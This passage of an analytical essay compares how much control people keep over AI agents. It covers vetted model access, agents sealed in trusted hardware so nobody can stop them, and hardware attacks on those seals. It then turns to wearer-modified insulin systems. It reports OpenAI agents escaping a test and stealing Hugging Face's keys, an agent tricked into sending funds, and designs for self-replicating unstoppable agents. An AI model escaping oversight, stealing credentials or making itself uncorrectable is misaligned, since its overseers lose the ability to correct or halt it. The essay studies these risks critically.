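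Vetting gives the provider information that no filter can get from the text of a request. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that American companies should move towards vetting and away from applying the same refusals to everybody. Delangue objected that all defenders need powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". He has a business reason to prefer open models, but his objection is serious because almost every organisation with a computer has to defend it, and a provider can't vet them all. Large companies with security departments will probably get approval first, though a small clinic may need the help more.

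Vetting may suit biology better. Relatively few laboratories need a model's help with dangerous viruses, and most of them already have to identify themselves to regulators and suppliers. A provider could therefore plausibly know its legitimate customers in biology, the field where Amodei thinks attackers have the greatest advantage.

Even an approved customer depends on the provider. The customer has to apply before an emergency, and the provider has to keep the service running and recognise the account during one. An intruder who has stolen a company's credentials might also be able to use its approved account, gaining access to a capable model with fewer safeguards. The customer also still has to send its logs to the provider. If Hugging Face had joined OpenAI's programme in June, it might have got its analysis done, but only by sending OpenAI the keys that OpenAI's agents had stolen.

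Vetted access also doesn't settle who pays the next time a model escapes from a test. Help Net Security notes that the two companies resolved the matter by bringing Hugging Face into the programme, which left that question open.

It is sensible for an organisation that can afford both to apply for vetted access and keep an open-weight model ready. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. The check matters because Sherman warns that Chinese models could contain backdoors, hidden flaws that somebody exploits later. Running the model without an internet connection would keep it from sending the logs elsewhere, but the model could still overlook a stolen key. A security team could test the model on logs from an old break-in where the team already knows what the intruder took.

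## Agents sealed so that nobody can change them

In every design so far, somebody can change the system. OpenAI can replace a hosted model overnight, and Hugging Face could have retrained its copy of GLM-5.2. A few developers have tried to build AI agents that nobody, including themselves, can change. The closest they have come is a language-model agent that runs inside a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor) and keeps its money and records on a blockchain.

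A blockchain is a shared record that many separately owned computers keep and check, so no single owner can rewrite it. People hold money on it in wallets, and anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money. A blockchain can also run programs, called smart contracts. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) points out that nobody can alter or stop a smart contract after its release, not even its author, unless the author built in a way to do so.

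### How the seal works

A language model needs far too much computing to run on a blockchain, where every computer repeats every step. The agent therefore runs on an ordinary server, whose owner could normally read the agent's memory or edit its program. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists four ways a trusted execution environment protects against this. The processor checks the program before starting it, hides its memory from the rest of the machine, guards the channels through which data arrives, and encrypts whatever the program stores.

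The program creates its own private key inside the protected area and never sends it out, so that the deployer, the person who starts the agent, cannot copy or misuse it.

Outsiders need evidence that the agent is sealed. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed proof is called remote attestation. If the deployer has published the code, anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare the two. A match shows that the published program is running on genuine hardware, but a program with a serious error will still pass the check.

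A developer who finds an error can start a corrected version, but that version has a different fingerprint. In a strict design, the processor won't release the old program's keys to the new one, so the faulty agent keeps its money and accounts. Locks that tie a model's weights to particular hardware are less restrictive, because they leave the developer in charge.

### tee_hee_he

In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal became famous on the social network X and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, held the passwords, so its followers couldn't tell whether a person was writing or choosing the posts. A promise not to interfere would not have helped much, because Ayrey could not have proved that he had forgotten the passwords.

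The AI developer Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots, built an agent called tee_hee_he to solve this problem. Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), a directory entry for the project, dates its code repository to 29 October 2024. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how the developers handed over the accounts:

1. They gave the sealed program the passwords to an e-mail account and an X account.
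2. The program checked that the e-mail account had no recovery options and replaced its password with a new one.
3. It did the same on X, linked the X account to that e-mail address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session through which a person could get back in.
4. It immediately produced an attestation that included the name of the X account, as proof that the program alone now controlled it.

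The agent then posted every 30 minutes. It also had an Ethereum wallet whose private key never left the protected area.

The developers limited the experiment in advance. Seven days after launch, the program would print the account's credentials in a log that they could read, so they could recover the account or pass it to another agent. Until then, they could stop the agent by switching off the single machine that ran it, but they couldn't edit it or post in its name.

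Nous Research overstates what was proved when it calls the agent "provably, fully-autonomous". The attestation proved who held the password, but followers still had to take the source of the text on trust. The protected area held the accounts, the agent's memory and the program that ran it, but not the language model. The program sent each request to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models, and the developers acknowledge that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Someone who controlled that step could have changed what the account posted without touching the sealed program.

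### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network launched a larger experiment, Spore.fun, on 25 December 2024. Phala rents out trusted execution environments on computers that belong to many owners. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 posts by the original agent between January and April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

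Each agent had to pay for its computing with the proceeds from a cryptocurrency token that it issued and promoted on X. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could create offspring with randomly altered settings. If it failed to do so within a set period, such as 14 days, the program was designed to delete itself and transfer any remaining money to a common fund. One rule was that "AI must be created only by AI".

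The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original of these 14 agents was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to rent one data-centre processor at $3 an hour for more than four years if the holdings kept their value.

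Traders known as snipers, many of them automated, bought up tokens as soon as they appeared and left the new agents without funds. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, and later another that tried several launches and abandoned any that looked suspicious. These patches kept the experiment going, but they also show that its creators were still repairing it.

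Members of the public could change the agents' behaviour without breaking any seal. The agents stored the messages they received and used them when writing later posts, so people who repeated an insult often enough could get an agent to repeat it too. Adam and Eve began with identical code, but Adam's posts soon rejected a proposal that people should help design the agents' offspring, while Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination", although they also explain that the posts came from a language model working from two different sets of stored messages. That explanation is sufficient, and it shows that an agent with a fixed program doesn't have fixed behaviour if its memory keeps growing.

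Hu and Rong have given two accounts of whether the developers could stop an agent. In *Spore in the Wild*, they write that the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent. In *Sovereign Agents*, they write that not even the original developers could stop one. The account in *Spore in the Wild*, the earlier paper, is probably more reliable because that study interviewed the developers, unless the team later removed the switch. People who bought the tokens had good reason to want to know which was true. They also had some influence, because holders of a parent's tokens voted on its offspring's characteristics, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

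### What is fixed and what depends on others

The table shows how much of each experiment the seal covered.

| Part | tee_hee_he | Spore.fun |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Fixed while it ran | Inside the protected area, but the developers patched how agents launched offspring |
| Passwords and keys | Sealed, with the account's credentials released after seven days | Sealed |
| Language model | Supplied through OpenRouter | Run on Phala's network |
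| Memory | Grew with use | Changed with messages from the public |
| Machine | One server that the developers could switch off | Computers belonging to Phala's hosts |
| Audience | X could suspend the account | X could suspend the account |

A model supplier can have more power over an agent than the agent's deployer does. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, note that if an agent uses a hosted model, the provider can halt it at once by banning the account or retiring the model. An open-weight model removes this dependence, because the agent can run its own copy inside a protected area on a graphics processor. Building an agent that outsiders can't change therefore requires the kind of model they can most easily modify. The deployer can also remove the model's safeguards before sealing the agent.

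A chip maker such as Intel vouches for the hardware. An attestation shows whether the machine has a version of its basic software that is known to be secure, so users have reason to stop trusting an agent if Intel declares that version unsafe. The machine's owner can't look inside the protected area but can unplug the machine. A network like Phala reduces that power by letting an agent move to another host if the agent can pay.

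X had the most direct control over the agents' income. Its limit of 2,400 posts a day did little to restrict the original Spore.fun agent, which averaged only about 143. But in April 2025 X introduced a policy against "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour, under which it could suspend an agent. An agent that earned its income by promoting a token could then keep running only on its savings.

Hu and Rong call these differences degrees of "infrastructural hardness", meaning how strongly the underlying systems resist being stopped by one party. An agent can also be beyond others' control in only one respect. Freysa, an agent in a public game, guarded a pool of prize money that people could get only by persuading it to pay. Its control was real but covered only the money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes a similar point about the many agents that companies advertise as autonomous because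 they have a wallet. The wallet lets them pay without a person's approval, but an administrator can still shut down the server.

### How strong the hardware is

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from fully updated machines. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

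The attack undermines both parts of the seal. Someone who extracts an agent's private key can take its money and act in its name, and someone who extracts an attestation key can forge a proof that an agent they control is sealed. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a proof for a program with a nonsensical fingerprint, and it passed at Intel's highest level of trust. They also demonstrated the forgery against a test version of a system from Flashbots, whose Teleport project had helped build tee_hee_he, which used the same Intel technology.

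Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the technology isn't meant to withstand this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires changes to the processor, so updates can't protect machines already in use.

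Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. The result concerns one older generation of chips, but the keys those chips use to authenticate themselves depend on that secret.

Physical attacks may be an acceptable risk for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because, as *TEE Anchor* notes, machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected. The risk is greater for sealed agents on open networks, where a stranger may own the machine and have plenty of time to attack it. The researchers behind an earlier attack of this kind advised such networks not to accept just anyone as a trusted host. But a network that follows this advice needs somebody to approve the hosts, and a government or a criminal can then pressure that person,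 which is what the designers of sealed agents wanted to avoid.

These weaknesses don't provide a useful way to repair a faulty agent either. When an agent runs on a stranger's computer, its deployer usually can't access the machine, but a dishonest host can. A flaw in the seal may therefore let the host break into the agent without giving the deployer a way to fix it.

### The DAO and the cost of having no repair

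The best-known failure of unchangeable code is that of The DAO, an investment fund that did not use AI. It launched in 2016 as a smart contract on Ethereum and had no managers. Investors would vote on which projects to support, and the contract would send those projects money. People put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. That June, somebody exploited a flaw in the code to move 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund, into a separate contract. Investors could see this happening, but nobody could correct the code.

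The fund's rules held the withdrawn money for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to propose a hard fork, a change to the software that every computer on the network runs. The fork would move the money to a new contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the change in July. A minority objected that a blockchain was meant to make such interventions impossible, and kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites the case as evidence of how hard it is to halt even one contract.

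The repair worked, but it is a poor precedent for AI agents. The DAO held roughly 14% of all the ether in existence, so almost everyone on the network had a reason to care. A community is unlikely to split over a chatbot with $114,000. A fork also can change only the blockchain's record, so it could empty an agent's wallet, but the program would keep running on its server until the agent's prepaid time ran out or the host switched it off.

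Small errors by AI agents are already expensive. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that was supposed to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but a blockchain has no equivalent. Marino and Juels also imagine an agent that is told by its owner to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the owner stopped the agent the same day, the contract could go on attracting victims.

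### The case for sealing

People mainly want sealed agents because they distrust whoever would otherwise be in charge. Hu and colleagues interviewed developers, founders and experts, whose main motives included privacy, community ownership and resistance to censorship. Some supporters trust such agents because no operator could manipulate them.

Sealing an agent is an advantage when it looks after other people's money. Suppose ten bakeries pool $50,000 to buy flour together. If one of the owners holds the money, that owner might borrow from it in a bad month or hand it over under threat. If a sealed agent holds it, no person has the key, so there is nobody to bribe or threaten. The bakeries can also inspect the program before they pay in, and they know it will be the same a year later. Customers of a hosted assistant have no such assurance, as OpenAI's customers found when the company shortened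 its notice for retiring GPT-4.1.

But the bakeries may not need an AI agent for this. If the rule is to pay the mill once eight of the ten have confirmed the delivery, an ordinary smart contract can apply it. They need a language model only if something calls for judgement, such as a complaint that the flour arrived damp. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a smart contract does the same thing every time, while an agent interprets language, works with incomplete information and may change its plan. The paper also states, "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy." The seal guarantees that the agent's program runs as written, but this is a much weaker assurance when the program's decisions are hard to predict.

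Without an operator, there is nobody to bribe, but an attacker can still trick the agent into making a bad decision. Marino and Juels report that an attacker got an agent called AIxbt to send about $100,000 worth of ether. A human treasurer who had been tricked like this would be more careful afterwards, and the treasurer's employer could change the payment rules. A sealed agent with the same weakness would remain vulnerable to anyone who learned about it.

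### The case against

The most serious objection to sealed agents is that nobody can correct them. Hu and colleagues argue that language models make errors, invent facts and can act against people's intentions, and that sealing such a model against outside interference can make the harm worse. Developers of ordinary software find many of their mistakes only after release, and there is no reason to expect agents to be different. The Spore.fun team needed two patches for a single problem within a few months.

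It is also hard to say who is responsible. Hu and Rong examine the layers beneath an agent and find that each party can blame another. The host can't see what it is running, the blockchain's operators process every valid transaction, and the chip maker has designed a system that it can't enter remotely. Even if a court identifies and punishes the deployer, the agent may keep running.

Their conclusion that accountability "systematically evaporates" goes too far. A person who knowingly starts a system that nobody can stop has made a decision, and a court can reasonably hold that person liable for the foreseeable results. In practice, that person may be hard to find if they acted under a pseudonym, perhaps in another country. Punishing them also wouldn't stop the system from harming more people.

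Hu and Fangting consider an agent whose owner loses control of it without any bad intent, by dying or losing the keys. The agent keeps running until it runs out of money, and years later anyone could revive it by paying into its wallet. By then its memory would have changed and nobody would be checking what it did.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a further step, in which an agent earns more than it costs to run, rents more computers and installs copies of itself on them. It argues that the technology for this already exists. Spore.fun's results suggest that earning enough money is a bigger obstacle than the technology, since 13 of its 14 agents were gone within five months, despite a boom in such tokens. More capable models may well do better. The agents that OpenAI lost control of in July 2026 were more capable, but Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that they did not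 copy their weights or try to obtain other computers. OpenAI could therefore still shut them down.

Outsiders still have some control through the financial services a sealed agent uses. Marino and Juels list exchanges, where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the issuers of stablecoins, tokens that follow the value of a currency such as the dollar. Many of these issuers can freeze funds. This can make a harmful agent poorer but can't correct it, and the agent or its owner may choose services that enforce the rules badly.

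### Compromises

A designer can seal an agent's keys but leave the limits on their use adjustable. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a service called Turnkey, which keeps an agent's private key in a trusted execution environment and signs a payment only if it meets certain conditions. The owner can cap the amount, restrict who may receive money or limit how often the agent pays. A cap of $1,000 would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. Whoever sets the conditions still has power over the agent, even without holding the key.

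Another compromise is to delay changes. The developers could publish a new version, say, seven days before it takes effect, so that users who dislike it can withdraw their money first. This protects users from a developer who has turned dishonest. But that delay is much too long for an emergency, since the whole attack on Hugging Face took about four and a half days. A sensible design would therefore separate the power to stop an agent from the power to change it, and delay only the changes.

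Several people could share the power to stop it. Suppose five organisations each hold a key and any three of them can halt the agent. If each has a 10% chance of giving in to bribery or threats, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do so is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

With a single operator it would be 10%. The arrangement is also more dependable in an emergency. If each organisation has a 10% chance of being unreachable, at least three of the five will be available 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for one operator. These figures are too optimistic if the five are alike, because a single court order or power cut might affect them all. But even a corrupt majority could only stop the agent, not take its money or rewrite its program.

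Hu and Fangting explore where such precautions lead in a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. Their imagined designers add waiting periods and a chance to challenge each transfer, but attackers get around every rule. Each fix brings back another registrar or court of the kind blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promises a system without trusted people, but it is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know which people they are trusting.

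Remote attestation works equally well for a program with a kill switch. If the published code lets three of five named organisations stop the agent and makes changes take seven days, the proof covers those rules too, and the ten bakeries can read them before paying in. The bakeries would give up very little of what makes a sealed agent attractive, and three of the organisations could still stop it if it began paying for flour that never arrived. Some supporters nevertheless regard any kill switch as a betrayal of the design, and Hu and Rong agree that it contradicts the aim of removing trusted parties.

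## Insulin-dosing systems that their wearers modify

Nobody can change a sealed agent, not even the person who started it. At the other extreme, some people with type 1 diabetes wear insulin-dosing machines whose software they can rewrite. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (sugar), so they have to supply it. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death.

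Insulin-dosing systems that their wearers modify are the best-documented case of human-AI integration, in which a machine works continuously as part of a person who can adjust it. However, most of these systems contain little that an AI researcher would call AI.

By 2014, a person could buy an insulin pump and a sensor that measures glucose just under the skin, but the two didn't work together. Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019) recounts how patients used a security flaw in old Medtronic pumps to control them with their own program. They published the program as OpenAPS. AndroidAPS later brought OpenAPS's method to Android phones, while Loop, which runs on iPhones, uses its own method. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, count at least 3,262 people who had reported using such a system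 by March 2024. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact in Users* estimates the number of users at more than 10,000.

### From a sensor reading to a dose

An insulin pump normally delivers a slow background supply of insulin, called the basal rate. In an automated system, the sensor sends a glucose reading to the phone about every five minutes. The phone predicts the wearer's glucose over the next few hours from recent readings, the insulin still active in the body and any food the wearer has entered. It then adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers.

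LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*, part of Loop's documentation, gives the formula for a correction:

dose = (predicted glucose − target glucose) / insulin sensitivity

Insulin sensitivity is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers this particular person's glucose. Suppose Loop predicts a level of 200 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), the wearer's target is 100, and one unit lowers it by 50:

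dose = (200 − 100) / 50 = 2 units

Loop calculates the rate needed to deliver those 2 units over half an hour, which adds 4 units an hour to the basal rate. If the wearer's usual rate is 1 unit an hour, the new rate is 5. This is below the maximum of 6 that the wearer has set, so Loop sends the command to the pump. Five minutes later, a new reading arrives and Loop repeats the calculation.

The table shows what happens with the same settings and other predictions.

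| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Correction (units) | Rate from the formula (units per hour) | Rate the pump delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 200 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Loop also stops the basal supply if it predicts that glucose will fall below a safety threshold at any point. If the phone's battery dies or the phone otherwise loses contact with the pump, the last command runs for at most 30 minutes. The pump then goes back to its usual rate and works as an ordinary insulin pump.

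### What wearers change

Most changes are to settings, such as the target, the insulin sensitivity and the maximum rate. These are medical decisions, and a mistake can be dangerous. If the wearer in the example enters a sensitivity of 25 instead of 50, the formula gives a dose of 4 units, which would actually lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, from 200 to zero. The maximum rate limits the damage at first. At 6 units an hour, the pump delivers 3 units in the first half hour, of which 0.5 is the normal supply. The extra 2.5 units will lower glucose by 125 mg/dL, to 75. New readings should meanwhile show glucose falling faster than Loop predicted, but the wearer cannot remove insulin that the pump has already delivered.

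AndroidAPS has further limits in its program code. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* lists the most active insulin the program allows: 3 units for a child, 7 for a teenager and 12 for most adults. Since the code is public, a determined wearer could change these limits too.

Some users rewrite the code of their insulin-dosing systems. Diabettech's *DynamicISF*, a blog post about adjusting insulin sensitivity automatically, offered readers its author's own test version of AndroidAPS. A commenter who signed as a concerned clinician objected that, among hundreds of patients, sensitivity varied much less than the post implied. Readers of the blog had to decide who was right, though wearers of a commercial system would rarely get to see such an argument about their dosing method at all.

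Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) write in *Fully closed-loop systems* that OpenAPS has more adjustable settings than any other system of its kind. Ideally, they say, a specialist who understands diabetes, the algorithm and how people use machines would choose the settings, but there are few such specialists. Setting up one of these systems takes time, but they point out that many people without technical training have built one with the help of written guides and other users.

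### Conventional algorithms

Loop and OpenAPS are conventional algorithms with hand-written rules. Lal and colleagues say that users learned to run OpenAPS without entering their meals, and did so "without invoking artificial intelligence or machine learning". Some features adapt to the wearer. Autosens, a feature of AndroidAPS, adjusts the basal rate and insulin sensitivity according to how glucose has deviated from the program's predictions, but it does this by a fixed rule, not one learned from thousands of patients' records. Machine learning has appeared mainly in research. In 2024, for example, a team at the University of Virginia published a small trial of a neural network that it had trained to imitate a conventional controller.

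Insulin systems are a limited guide to AI because the effects of modifying them are easier to predict and check. A wearer who halves the sensitivity setting can work out on paper that every correction dose will double. Nobody can predict the effect of changing a language model's weights with a similar calculation. A glucose sensor also shows within hours whether a change to Loop has gone wrong, and success has a simple numerical definition. A company that fine-tunes a chat assistant may not discover for months that its answers have become less reliable about allergies.

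The protections around the algorithm carry over better, because they don't depend on how it works. A maximum dose or a return to the basal rate would be just as useful if a neural network made the predictions. Questions about who can send commands to the device, who supplies its parts and who repairs it don't depend on how the algorithm works either.

The argument that people may take risks with their own bodies applies less clearly to the many wearers who are children, because their parents choose and adjust the system for them. Parents have strong reasons to be careful, but the child bears the consequences of a mistake.

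### The CREATE trial

The strongest evidence on open-source insulin delivery comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The 97 participants were 48 children aged 7 to 15 and 49 people aged 16 to 70. Of these, 44 were assigned to AndroidAPS, and the other 53 used a pump with a glucose sensor that left dosing decisions to the wearer. The trial lasted 24 weeks, and its main measure was time in range, the share of the last two weeks that each person's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

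Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or an extra 3 hours and 21 minutes in range a day. According to the American Diabetes Association's *New Study Shows Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery is a Safe and Effective* (2022), 60% of the AndroidAPS users and 15% of the comparison group met the international target for time in range.

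Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis or severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in glucose. This is reassuring, but 44 people are too few to rule out rare accidents. A rule of thumb for a group with no accidents is to divide three by the number of people:

3 / 44 ≈ 7%

So the true risk of such an event over 24 weeks could still have been as high as about 7%. Two AndroidAPS users, a child and an adult, dropped out because of connection problems and frustration with the devices. MedTech Dive quotes the researchers' finding that faulty hardware burdened users more than the algorithm did.

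Dana Lewis, a founder of OpenAPS, was one of the researchers and had an interest in a good result. Still, an effect this large is hard to attribute to bias, because participants were randomly assigned and sensors recorded the readings automatically. The comparison group had no automated dosing, so the trial can't show that an open system does better than a locked one. Locked systems have achieved similar gains over ordinary care. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem's commercial pump, increased time in range by 12.4 percentage points compared with standard care in a trial of 102 children under six.

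The participants in CREATE also used one version of AndroidAPS, which the researchers had modified, instead of writing their own software. Their pump wasn't yet on sale. The trial therefore tested an algorithm that patients had developed, and it provides much less evidence about the safety of changing that algorithm at home.

### Open and commercial systems compared

Later evidence comes mostly from observational studies, in which patients or their doctors choose the system. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new Loop users for six months. The study had no comparison group, and the users' glucose was already fairly well controlled when they began. Several of the researchers worked for Tidepool, which was turning Loop into an approved product.

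*A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* summarises a British comparison of 30 people on open-source systems with 38 on the Medtronic 670G, an early commercial model. In the most recent study, published in September 2026, Hejla and colleagues examined the records of 198 Canadians aged 19 or younger, of whom 143 used open-source systems and 55 used Tandem's pump.

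| Study | Time in range with the open system | Time in range in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Burnside and colleagues | 71.2% | 54.5%, pump without automated dosing |
| Lum and colleagues | 73% | 67%, the same people before they started Loop |
| British comparison | 78.5% | 68.2%, Medtronic 670G |
| Hejla and colleagues, after 18 months | 62.1% | 61.9%, Tandem |

The open systems did better than the 670G but about the same as Tandem's pump. One likely reason is that commercial systems have improved, though the patients also differed. The Canadian result is uncertain, because only 30 of the 143 open-source users still had sensor data at 18 months, and the confidence interval includes differences of about 6 points in either direction. One person in each group had severe hypoglycaemia, and nobody had ketoacidosis. A diabetes clinic built and supported the open systems for these patients,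 so they had the benefits of open-source software without programming anything, which is probably how most people would want to use it.

It is also hard to say which locked system is best. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026) note in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* that no randomised trial has compared the commercial systems directly.

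Openness has made a clearer difference to what the systems can do. Commercial systems work best when the wearer tells them about every meal, which many people, especially the young, find hard to keep up. OpenAPS users asked for help with this, and its developers added features that detect an unexpected rise in glucose and respond with frequent small doses. Lal and colleagues report preliminary results from CLOSE IT, a trial in which adults used AndroidAPS for 12 weeks and then either kept announcing meals or stopped. After another 12 weeks, time in range was 69% for those who still announced meals and 66% for those who didn't. The adjusted difference of 2.2 points met the trial's standard for judging that stopping was no worse. As of January 2026, no commercial system had approval for use without meal announcements.

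Lal and colleagues include Lewis and others who develop and promote the open systems, so they aren't neutral. But they acknowledge that the evidence is early and that the algorithm still has difficulty with large meals and sudden exercise.

Repairs also work differently in locked and open systems. Many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, so outsiders can't inspect them and the manufacturer has to find and correct any fault. But the manufacturer also tests the correction and is accountable for it to a regulator, and wearers can call a support line. The open-source projects publish known faults and fixes, and users help one another in online forums. Wearers can install a fix as soon as it appears, but they have to hear about it first. People who had downloaded R1 1776 were in the same position when Perplexity repaired only its own servers.

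### The recall of Medtronic's pumps

The flaw that made OpenAPS possible also put the pumps' wearers at risk. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that a stranger nearby could connect to a pump by radio and change its settings to deliver too much insulin or stop the supply. Medtronic recalled the pumps on 27 June 2019. The American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) puts the number of American patients affected at about 4,000.

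Medtronic could not fix these models with an update, so wearers had to replace the whole pump. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the company offered a newer model for a discounted $399. The FDA knew of no patients harmed through the flaw. It later classified the recall as Class II, its middle level of seriousness. According to Medtronic's *URGENT* (2023), the company wrote to owners about the problem again in January 2023.

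Some patients had been looking for these older pumps because newer models lacked the flaw and so did not accept commands from OpenAPS. Nextgov described this demand two months before the recall. The FDA advised people waiting for a replacement to connect their pump only to Medtronic devices and software. Anyone who followed that advice had to stop using OpenAPS.

For some wearers, keeping the old pump may have been the better choice. The attack was possible, but nobody had reported one, an attacker had to be close by, and automated dosing helped every day. Keeping the pump was reasonable for an adult who understood the risk, but leaving the old pumps in use would be a bad policy for a manufacturer, because most owners weren't using OpenAPS and faced the risk without the benefit.

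A manufacturer could open a pump to its wearer but not to strangers by protecting the radio link with a secret key and giving the wearer the key. The wearer could then connect any program they trusted. The old Medtronic pumps had the worst combination for most people, since strangers could control them and the manufacturer couldn't fix them. Medtronic hadn't designed the pumps to be immutable, but their faults were permanent, like those of the sealed agents.

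In May 2019, the FDA had also warned patients against using glucose sensors, pumps and automated dosing systems that it had not authorised, including home-made ones (FDA, 2019). It had received one report of a patient who needed medical attention for an insulin overdose after combining an illegally marketed sensor system with an unauthorised dosing system. Nobody knows how many such accidents go unreported, so one report isn't enough to estimate how common they are. The danger may lie in the sensor readings, because a dosing program can follow its rules perfectly and still give too much insulin if those readings are wrong.

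### Tidepool Loop

Tidepool, a Californian non-profit, tried to keep the benefits of Loop while meeting the regulator's objections. Its head, Howard Look, told T1D Exchange that in 2018 Tidepool took the community's source code and brought it into the kind of quality system regulators require. Tidepool says the work included hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests.

The FDA (2023) cleared Tidepool Loop, an automated insulin-dosing app, in a letter of 23 January 2023. The agency placed the app in Class II, for devices of moderate risk, and found it substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023) reports that the app is available on prescription to people aged six and over. It adjusts the basal rate automatically, but the wearer must confirm a larger correction dose.

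The regulator had cleared Tidepool's app, which patients invented, but pump makers could still decide whether it reached users, because it needed pumps that would accept its commands. DiabetesWise reports that Medtronic and Tidepool gave up their plan for a compatible pump, while Insulet, another manufacturer, put its resources into its own automated system. A newer company, Sequel Med Tech, eventually sold the app as part of a system called twiist.

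Tidepool Loop gives its wearers less freedom than the original Loop. They can adjust their settings, but anyone who rewrites the program no longer has the version the FDA examined. Many patients will gladly accept this in exchange for tested software, a prescription and a company to call. Others can still build the original, whose code remains public, and their experiments benefit the cleared product. Having both options seems better than banning home-made systems or expecting everyone to build one.

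A similar arrangement could work for AI in medicine. A hospital could use a tested version of an open model, with a company responsible for it, while researchers kept modifying other copies. But a modified language model can put strangers at risk, so regulators have less reason to allow unregulated experiments with very capable models.

### The Argus II and a maker that withdrew

The Argus II retinal implant shows what can happen when wearers depend completely on one company. Second Sight, a Californian manufacturer, designed it for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera in the wearer's glasses sent images to a computer on their belt, which converted them into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. Wearers saw patterns of light, from which some could make out a doorway or the edge of a pavement.

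More than 350 people received the implant. Second Sight stopped making it in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went bankrupt. In 2022, an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum found that wearers had little or no help with repairs, replacement parts or software. If a wearer's glasses or belt computer failed, the implant in their eye became useless, and removing it would have required more surgery.

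When Medtronic recalled its pumps, diabetics had more options than Argus II wearers did. They could buy a different pump, go back to injections, or keep an old pump running with software that other patients maintained. No other company made a computer that worked with the Argus II, and its wearers had no published code to maintain.

Open software would have only partly helped the people with retinal implants. Volunteers might have maintained the image-processing program, and another manufacturer might have built a new belt computer if it had the designs. But with only 350 users in several countries, it would have been hard to find enough engineers and money, and a badly designed signal could have damaged the retina. The open-source insulin projects rely on sensors and pumps that companies mass-produce for a much larger market. If those companies stopped selling compatible models, OpenAPS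 users would be in trouble too, however good their code was.

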